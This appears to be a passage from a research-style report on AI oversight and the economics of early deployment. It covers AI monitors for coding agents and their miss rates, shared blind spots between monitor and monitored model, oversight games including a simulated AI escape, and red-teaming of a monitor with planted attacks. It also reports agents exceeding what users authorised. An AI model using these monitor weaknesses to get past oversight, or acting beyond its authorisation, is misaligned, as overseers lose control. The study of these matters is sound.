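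Output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026, and the company's total volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of human reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

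People at the company were reviewing more pull requests than before, but not enough to keep up with the increase. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the review percentages cover the same periods, the number people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

This did not obviously lower quality. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues point out that such measures miss many defects, as well as outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The lost reviews may have made little difference, or the harm may take longer to appear. An insurer would find it even harder to tell whether losing reviews had done harm, because patients contest so few refusals.

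The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

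### A fast filter and a slower second look

If people can't review everything an AI system does, another AI system might be able to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes an automated check in which a separate AI model decides whether to allow Claude Code's riskier actions, such as running a command. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, don't go through this check.

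The monitor works in two stages:

1. A fast filter gives a single yes-or-no answer without writing out any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block an action if in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the action, the same model looks again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user has to step in.

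Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of acceptable actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But on a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the two stages together missed 17%, while the filter alone missed 6.6%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

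### How many alarms are real?

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most of a monitor's alerts can be false when dangerous actions are rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones and 99,900 acceptable ones. The fast filter flags about 93 of the dangerous actions and 8,500 of the acceptable ones. The second look leaves about 400 of the acceptable actions flagged and wrongly clears 10 of the dangerous ones. The monitor therefore produces about 83 true alerts and 400 false ones, and misses 17 dangerous actions.

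About one alert in six is real. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, the monitor would raise about 8 true alerts and the same 400 false ones, so only one alert in 50 would be real. Someone who had to read those alerts would again be searching for rare targets, which people do badly. In Anthropic's product, most false alarms never reach a person, and the agent just has to make one more attempt.

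Suppose the insurer had a monitor with the same error rates for claims decisions. With five faults among 5,000 decisions, it would raise about 24 alerts a day, four of them real, and one doctor can read that many files in a day. The monitor would be cheap. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested automated monitors for programming agents. Their own design cost about $0.02 per task and typically took about three seconds per decision. The table assumes the same $0.02 for each claim, and that doctors catch half of the faults in the files they read.

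| Arrangement | Doctors needed | Cost per day | Faults caught per day, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review every decision | 208 | $167,000 | 2.5 |
| Doctors review a 2% sample | 4 | $3,300 | 0.05 |
| A monitor checks every decision and a doctor reads the alerts | 1 | $900 | 2.1 |

The monitor and one doctor would catch nearly as many faults as 208 doctors, at about 0.5% of the cost. The doctor might do better than the table assumes, because faults are much more common among the alerts than among ordinary files. Medical files are long, so checking a claim could cost far more than $0.02, but even at $1 a claim the total would be less than $6,000 a day.

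Machine monitors also don't get tired. In the test that compared Claude Code's check with human testers, Anthropic found that the check blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session had lasted. So the case for machine monitors is strong if their error rates on claims are close to those in the table, which come from programming.

### How reliable are the miss rates?

The 17% figure comes from nine misses among 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Measuring a rate of 17% to within 3 percentage points would take about 600 dangerous actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, someone would have to review about 600,000 actions to find that many.

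Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a monitor to detect.

Miss rates also vary greatly with the kind of work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's check on 128 requests that deliberately left unclear how much the agent was allowed to do. The check let through 81% of the unauthorized actions and blocked about 20% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they set out to test the hardest cases. The insurer may therefore learn little from a monitor's record on routine claims about how it handles claims where the policy's wording is ambiguous.

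Wu and colleagues found a smaller benefit than Anthropic's figures might suggest. They gave a programming agent 682 tasks that could easily go wrong. Without a monitor, 19.7% ended in harm, compared with 14.8% with Anthropic's check. They used an OpenAI model to make the check's decisions, so the result may differ for Anthropic's own product. Their own monitor reduced the rate to 6.7%. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and examines what the command did before deciding whether to keep the result.

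Wu and colleagues also tested the monitor with and without this evidence on a second set of tasks. Each dangerous task was paired with a harmless one whose request and command looked the same. Without evidence of what the commands did, the monitor blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous ones still ended in harm. With the evidence, it blocked 1% of the harmless tasks, and 7.8% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. Wu and colleagues were testing their own design, but the principle is plausible. An insurer's monitor that reads only the refusal letter cannot tell whether the patient's records support the refusal, however strict it is.

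### Shared blind spots

The monitor and the system it watches may make the same mistakes. If a claims system misreads a certain kind of scan report and refuses to cover the operation, a monitor built on the same model may misread the report in the same way and find the refusal well supported. The monitor would then miss a larger share of that system's errors than of errors in general.

When one of two copies of a model fails, the other usually seems to fail too. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran pairs of agents on 18,000 tasks in which the first agent handed its work to the second. When both agents were copies of the same small model, both failed in 90% of the cases where either one did. Using a different model for the second agent made them less likely to fail together. Choosing one from another company made no significant further difference, although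 the researchers had predicted it would. This is a preprint by independent researchers, and the 90% figure comes from a single small model.

Even models from different developers tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since tempting wrong answers attract people too. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people directly, using 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. For human forecasters, the figure is usually between 0.1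 and 0.3.

The problem may grow as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also had nine models judge other models' answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues observed one way this can happen. A judge will mark another model's wrong answer as correct if it would give the same wrong answer itself.

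If an operator runs two systems and sends a case to a person only when they disagree, the person can miss most of the dangerous errors. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested this arrangement with two classifiers that were each wrong in just under 20% of cases. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. Of the dangerous errors, in which the combined system underestimated how serious a case was, 90.6% occurred when the two classifiers agreed, so a person who looked only at disagreements would not have seen them.

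Most of these studies measured whether two models give the same wrong answer to the same question. A monitor can answer a different question using different evidence. The claims system has to decide whether an operation is medically necessary, while the monitor could check whether each fact in the refusal letter appears in the records. A model that fails at the first task might still succeed at the second. None of these studies measured how much these differences reduce shared errors, so the insurer would have to test its monitor on errors its own claims system has made.

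### Who checks the monitor?

A good monitor is hard to check by sampling. In the example with 100,000 actions, the monitor allows about 99,500, of which 17 are dangerous, or about 1 in 5,900. If the insurer's doctors reviewed 100 allowed decisions a day and caught half of the faults they saw, they would find one about every four months. By then the developer might well have replaced the system, the monitor or both.

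Planted faults work better for testing an AI monitor than a human one. The insurer can run thousands of them past the AI monitor overnight without disturbing anyone's work or making the monitor more alert than usual. The planted faults still need to resemble the errors the insurer's system makes. One way to find such faults is to ask outsiders to look for weaknesses. The insurer can then test the repaired monitor on cases its developer has never seen.

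Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, the outside evaluator that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then improved the monitor. On new attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The new misses are a reason to retest a monitor after every update, as one would retest the system it watches.

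### When the watched system is stronger

A monitor has to be cheap to run because it checks everything, so an operator may be tempted to use a smaller, less capable model than the one being monitored. In Wu and colleagues' second set of tasks, giving the monitor a weaker model raised the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 7.8% to 33.3%, even though the weaker model had the same evidence.

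Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied such gaps by having models play games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player who is 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the watched system's general ability was 400 points above the overseer's:

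| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate between two models | 51.7% |
| Finding a secret opponent in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding flaws planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated escape by an AI system | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to work. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

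The results depended heavily on the task. Better models were better judges of debates, but better debaters were no more successful at misleading the judges. An operator might therefore gain more by choosing a task that favours the monitor than by buying a slightly stronger one. The games are much simpler than real work, and the researchers told one side to defeat the other. Most known faults of AI agents look like overeagerness or error, and a system that isn't trying to hide its faults should be easier to monitor than these results suggest.

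An insurer that upgrades its claims system but keeps its old monitor widens the gap between them. The monitor's cost and false alarm rate might not change, so the insurer would have to repeat its tests with faults from the new system to find out whether the miss rate had risen.

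## Why can it pay to deploy before a system is understood?

Suppose the insurer has tested its claims system and must decide whether to watch it for another month. During that month the software would process the same claims as the human examiners, but only the examiners' decisions would count. The insurer gains from waiting if

*q* × *d* × *s* × *H* > the profit it loses in a month

Here *q* is the chance that the system has a serious flaw, *d* is the chance that the extra month reveals it, *H* is the harm the flaw would otherwise do, and *s* is the share of that harm the insurer bears.

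If *q* is 5%, *d* is 40% and *H* is $200 million, another month of watching prevents $4 million of harm on average. But if the insurer bears only a quarter of the harm, waiting saves it only $1 million on average. If waiting also costs it $2 million in profit, it deploys, and it would wait only if it bore more than half of the harm.

Several things keep the deploying company's share of a loss low. When an insurer refuses to cover an operation, a patient who goes without it bears most of the loss, and patients contest few refusals. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so an insurer worth $50 million couldn't bear more than a quarter of a $200 million loss, even if a court ordered it to.

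Even an insurer that bore all the harm would deploy before it was certain there was no flaw. After one month without bad news, the chance of a flaw falls from 5% to about 3.1%, and a second month of watching is worth $2.4 million. After two months the chance is about 1.9%, and a third month is worth only $1.5 million. That is less than the profit lost by waiting, so the insurer would deploy after two months.

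An operator has less reason to wait for a flaw that takes longer to show. If it takes a year to learn whether a refusal was right, the insurer learns almost nothing in a month, so it has to weigh the harm prevented by waiting a whole year against the profit lost. Even if a year of watching were certain to expose the flaw, it would prevent $10 million of harm on average and cost $24 million in lost profit.

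The calculation so far leaves out what patients gain from the system. If faster approvals were worth $3 million a month to them, a month's delay would cost $5 million in all, more than the $4 million of harm it prevents. Deploying at once would then be better overall, so early deployment doesn't by itself show that a firm is reckless.

### When a rival is about to deploy

Competition raises the private cost of waiting. Suppose a rival insurer will launch its own system this month and permanently take customers worth $3 million from any insurer that waits. This raises the insurer's cost of waiting to $5 million, so it would deploy even if it bore all of the harm. But the rival gains the customers the insurer loses, so the $3 million is not a loss to society. Leaving aside any gain to patients, society would still be better off if both insurers waited.

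*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of this problem for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

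Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing on its own. Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level, because there is a prize only if the winner avoids a disaster. On the other side, the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

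safety level = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and 60% for five. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

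Their most surprising result is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes chances. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 42%, because a leader with a close rival takes chances too. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

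### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk rises.

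Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose a firm's rivals will run a 20% risk of a catastrophe that would cost the firm 100. If the firm stays out of the race, it expects to lose 20. If it joins, the risk rises to 25%, but if there is no catastrophe, it has a one in three chance of winning a prize worth 30. It then expects to lose 25 and gain 7.5, a net loss of 17.5. The firm is better off joining, although it would rather nobody had raced.

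According to the university's account, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. This also gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. But limiting firms' computing power would not always help. When there are few competitors, extra resources may make the outcome safer, because firms can devote more to safety as well as speed.

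### Does greater danger slow the race?

Race models disagree about this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats deployment as an investment that a firm can make now or later. Being able to wait is normally valuable because the firm may learn something. When the winner takes nearly everything, waiting is worth less, and firms may deploy at an expected loss. In this model, they do so under a wider range of conditions when the catastrophic risk is greater.

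Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can observe each other and change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the hazard is low, and may either race or keep to a safe pace when it is intermediate. When the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without a government.

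The two models probably differ because their firms have different amounts to protect by being cautious. Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn profits along the way, which they could lose in a disaster, while a firm that has fallen behind in a winner-takes-all race has little to lose.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react to one another. AI developers can watch and respond to one another over months or years, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to reality.

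In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate two reasons why firms rush: each bears only part of the danger it creates, and each wants to finish first. In his main example, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Gan removes the two causes in both possible orders and averages the results, which attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the contest to finish first. That share is 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

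These are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the developers would choose the speed he had assumed. His model therefore can't show how strong the contest is in reality, but it is more useful for comparing policies. When one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Safety audits don't slow the race in his model, because each developer still gains as much from going faster. He applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026.

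*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. If people do overestimate the benefits, some of the pressure to race comes from a mistake that better information could correct.

All these models fit developers of the most capable AI better than an insurer. The first insurer to automate its claims doesn't win the whole market, and a rival's faulty claims system doesn't destroy everyone else's business. A race among developers may still affect an insurer if it buys software from one that cut its testing short to stay ahead.

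### Cheap work and expensive checking

A firm with no rivals may also skip the checking if it costs too much. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will happen more and more, because the cost of automating a task is falling while the cost of verifying the result is not. They write the two costs as

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

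cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

Doubling the computing power halves the first cost. The second, the cost of verification, depends on human time and on how long it takes to learn whether a decision was right. Catalini and colleagues count delay as a cost because the person who approved a decision remains answerable for an undetected mistake. By their formula, a refusal that takes a year to prove right or wrong costs 365 times as much to verify as a billing code that is rejected the next day. A doctor with twice the experience can verify the refusal at half the cost, unless the doctor's wage is also twice as high.

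An operator automates a task if software is cheaper than a person, and verifies the result if verification costs less than the operator is willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap enough to automate but too expensive to verify. For these tasks, the operator may find it profitable to deploy the software without verification and accept its own share of the losses.

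The insurer's figures show how skipping a review can benefit an insurer but not society. A doctor's 20-minute review costs $33. Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 is faulty, each faulty decision does $100,000 of harm, and doctors catch half of the faults they see. A review then prevents $50 of harm on average, so it is worth doing for society. But an insurer that bears a quarter of the harm avoids only $12.50 in losses, so it skips the review. If each faulty decision does only $20,000 of harm, a review prevents $10 of harm on average, and skipping it makes sense for society too.

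Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become harder over time. People gain the experience to check work by doing that work themselves, and automation removes the junior jobs where they used to get that experience. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at practice divided by the rate at which experience fades. If automation halves the practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles. Experts also speed up their own replacement, because developers can train the next system on their corrections.

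This is a theory, and Catalini and colleagues did not measure either cost for any real task. They assume, for instance, that verification costs fall in exact proportion to experience. They point out that AI first became popular for conversation, images and short code, where people can check the result in seconds. This fits the theory, but those products may also have become popular because they were cheap and easy to try.

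The conclusion Catalini and colleagues reach also depends on how well software can check software. By the earlier estimates, an automated monitor and one doctor could catch nearly as many faults as 208 doctors, at a tiny fraction of the cost. They regard relying on such a monitor as a trap, because it may miss the same faults as the system it checks, leaving the operator with unjustified confidence. The studies of correlated errors support this concern, but they don't show that shared errors cancel out most of the benefit. Even within the theory, the trend isn't inevitable, because better records can shorten the feedback delay, simulated cases can replace lost practice, and legal liability can make operators willing to spend more on checking.

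### Learning that requires use

Some flaws appear only when people use a system, because real claims differ from test claims. Delaying deployment protects patients from these flaws but doesn't reveal them.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) built a two-period model in which society doesn't know at first whether an AI technology is harmful. The more widely people use it in the first period, the more likely any harm is to come to light. He compares this with "lab learning", in which evidence arrives without anyone using the technology.

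Suppose the claims system yields $1 million in benefits per period, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does $4 million of damage per period. If the insurer learns nothing from using it, the system loses $200,000 per period on average and isn't worth adopting. But adopting it can pay if one period of use is certain to reveal any harm. The insurer accepts the expected loss of $200,000 in the first period. In the second, it either withdraws a harmful system or, 70% of the time, earns $1 million from a sound one. These figures ignore interest and the cost of testing.

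| What the insurer does | Expected value over two periods |
|---|---|
| Uses the system now and can withdraw it | +$500,000 |
| Uses the system now and can't withdraw it | −$400,000 |
| Tests first, and the tests catch every harmful system | +$700,000 |
| Tests first, and the tests catch half of harmful systems | +$250,000 |

Testing first is better only if the tests would catch a harmful system at least 78% of the time. With weaker tests, the insurer does better by deploying and watching what happens, provided it can withdraw the system.

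That argument works only if use reliably reveals harm, which Gans assumes happens when adoption is complete. An insurer that relied on appeals would learn much less. If a period of use had a one in four chance of exposing a harmful system, deploying would lose $175,000 on average, even if the insurer could withdraw the system at any time. Deployment would break even if that chance were about 44%. Someone who defends early deployment as a way to learn therefore has to show that the operator is collecting the evidence. The averages also leave out whether it is fair for patients in the first period to be harmed while later patients benefit from what is learned.

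When adoption can't be reversed, starting small may be the best compromise. Suppose the chance of harm is 20% instead of 30%, and the insurer can never reduce its use of the system. Using it fully from the start is then worth $400,000 over the two periods. Waiting until the second period to use it is worth $200,000. Using it for half of all claims at first, and expanding only if no harm appears, is worth $450,000. The small start gives up some early benefit, but it limits how much the insurer must keep using the system if it turns out to be harmful.

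### How slowly should a whole economy adopt?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask the same question about an entire economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and some sectors that adopt it will be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none will occur.

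In their example, there is initially a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and leaves half of those sectors unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best course is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

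Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes future output more important relative to today's, so a few years' delay matters less than avoiding a permanent loss. But if the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, adoption should be faster when growth is faster.

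Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order, because the sectors where a disaster would hurt the public most aren't necessarily those where it would hurt the firms most. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a tax on use equal to the expected harm a firm doesn't bear. In the opening example, the tax for deploying a month early would be $3 million, enough to make the insurer wait. Setting such a tax for each sector requires a lot of information. A cruder option is to let low-risk sectors adopt freely and keep the most dangerous ones out until the technology has a better record.

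The 40 to 60 years shouldn't be taken as a recommended timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, and Gans shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or increase the risks, but leave both possibilities to later work. They also note that faster adoption can be better if regulation can prevent misuse.

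### Liability, insurance and reputation

A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to wait even without a special tax. If courts made the insurer in the opening example bear 60% of the harm, another month of watching would be worth $2.4 million to it, so it would give up the $2 million in profit and wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that private liability raises the cost of unsafe deployment, even in a race.

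Reputation can have the same effect. An insurer that became known for wrongful refusals could lose employers' contracts worth more than any court award. Its total loss might exceed the harm it had done, and it would then wait longer to deploy than is best for society. As with the financial adviser, the restraint lasts only while the reputation is worth more than the firm could gain by exploiting it.

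Both restraints work only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to the system. A patient who never learns that a refusal was wrong will not sue or warn others. Liability insurance spreads losses that would bankrupt a single firm, but it weakens the firm's incentive to be careful unless the premium reflects the risk. Underwriters usually set premiums from past losses, and a new AI system has no such history. Catalini and colleagues therefore want standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit.

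Liability can also go too far. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Patients may have lost some useful implants along with the dangerous ones, though fewer patents don't necessarily mean worse care.

### What can be undone

In the opening calculation, a flaw does all $200 million of its harm as soon as the system is in use. An agent that published every patient's medical records might do its harm in an afternoon, but the harm from wrongful refusals usually builds up more slowly. Suppose the flaw does $10 million of harm a month for up to 20 months, and the insurer has a 40% chance each month of spotting it in use and can then switch the system off immediately. A flawed system would do about $25 million of harm on average before it was stopped. Another month of testing beforehand would be worth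 only $500,000 to society but would cost $2 million.

Most of that difference comes from good monitoring. If the insurer had only a 5% chance each month of spotting the flaw after deployment, the average harm would be about $128 million. The extra month of testing, with its 40% chance of finding the flaw, would then be worth $2.6 million, and waiting would again be the better choice.

The case for early deployment is therefore strong when harm builds up gradually, the operator is likely to notice it, and the old way of working is still available. The case for delay is stronger when a single action can do most of the damage, when evidence arrives late, or when nobody can return to the old way of working. Both arguments can apply to the same insurance claims system. The insurer can recover the money from a wrong approval, but it can't restore the months that a cancer patient lost to a wrong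 refusal.

The decision to deploy a system can also become harder to reverse over time, as Collingridge warned. An insurer that has let its examiners go may keep a system it knows is flawed because it has no one else to decide 5,000 claims a day. If it has used the savings to cut its prices, abandoning the system would also mean raising them again while its rivals didn't.

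## What has happened when systems were deployed early?

An insurer deciding whether to test for another month can only estimate how likely a serious flaw is and how much harm it would do. Some operators have learned this after launch. Two governments used software to accuse people of owing them money, hundreds of American hospitals installed an alarm for a deadly condition, and manufacturers sold AI medical devices with no reported clinical testing. The records of these cases have some gaps, but they show what people knew at launch, how long the faults lasted, who found them and what harm they did.

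### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to catch people who had claimed benefits they weren't entitled to. The system could issue a finding of fraud without anyone checking it. Bridge Michigan, a local news outlet, reports that the system's designers intended it to work without human oversight.

Its findings were wrong 93% of the time, according to a letter from the agency's director to the state's auditor general (Dale, 2023). In about 28,000 other cases, the software identified the suspected fraud but staff played some part in the decision. By May 2017, the agency had re-examined 14,454 of these cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). Human involvement may have helped, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. Even so,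 staff were a poor safeguard, because almost half of the re-examined accusations they let through were wrong.

In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged people's quarterly wages across the weeks of the quarter. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which averages to $500 a week, so an honest claimant appears to have worked the whole quarter and hidden it.

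An afternoon spent comparing a few files with the matching weekly pay records would have revealed the problem in Michigan, without 30,000 reviews. If 93% of findings are wrong, the chance that three picked at random are all sound is about 1 in 3,000. The failure therefore had nothing to do with the difficulty of proving that a system is very reliable.

The people accused were well placed to report the fault, but the agency was slow to act on what they said. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two of their cases. In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June and did not withdraw the accusation until the end of September. Teddy Broe missed his notices because the agency sent them to an online account he had stopped using when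 his benefits ended. The agency took his refunds too, and at first rejected his appeal as late. Both men eventually got their money back.

The agency issued the finding against Broe in July 2014 and stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, so the practice lasted at least a year. Finding out how bad the results had been took longer. In December 2016, Michigan Public (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, was still pressing the state to review every automated finding. He also said that running the system without human decisions had violated federal law.

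Bridge Michigan reports that 40,000 people were wrongly flagged. The state settled a class action for $20 million in the autumn of 2022, or about $500 per person. It also awarded a $78 million contract to replace the system. A few months before the settlement, the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages over violations of this kind, which it had never specifically held before. During the year or more when the agency was using the software to accuse people, it had little reason to expect that it would have to compensate them.

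### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved much the same mistake, though it used simple automation rather than AI. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax office data, averaged the income over time, and sent debt notices to people whose figures didn't match. According to the summary published with the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, a minister proposed the scheme as a budget measure in 2015. It began as a pilot that year and expanded in later budgets.

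The scheme grew despite the pilot, which was supposed to reveal problems before they spread. Even a non-expert could see the weakness in the method. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, according to The New Daily (2023).

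Recipients, lawyers and tribunals identified the fault long before the government gave up the scheme. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA, says that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it going until November 2019. In the meantime, many tribunal decisions rejected the use of averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but the software kept calculating everyone else's debts in the same way.

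Over four and a half years, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

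### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a disordered reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. Doctors want to treat it early, and Epic, which sells electronic health record software, offers hospitals a model that warns them which patients are at risk. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as one of the most widely deployed models of its kind. The first version gave each piece of patient information a fixed weight that was the same at every hospital.

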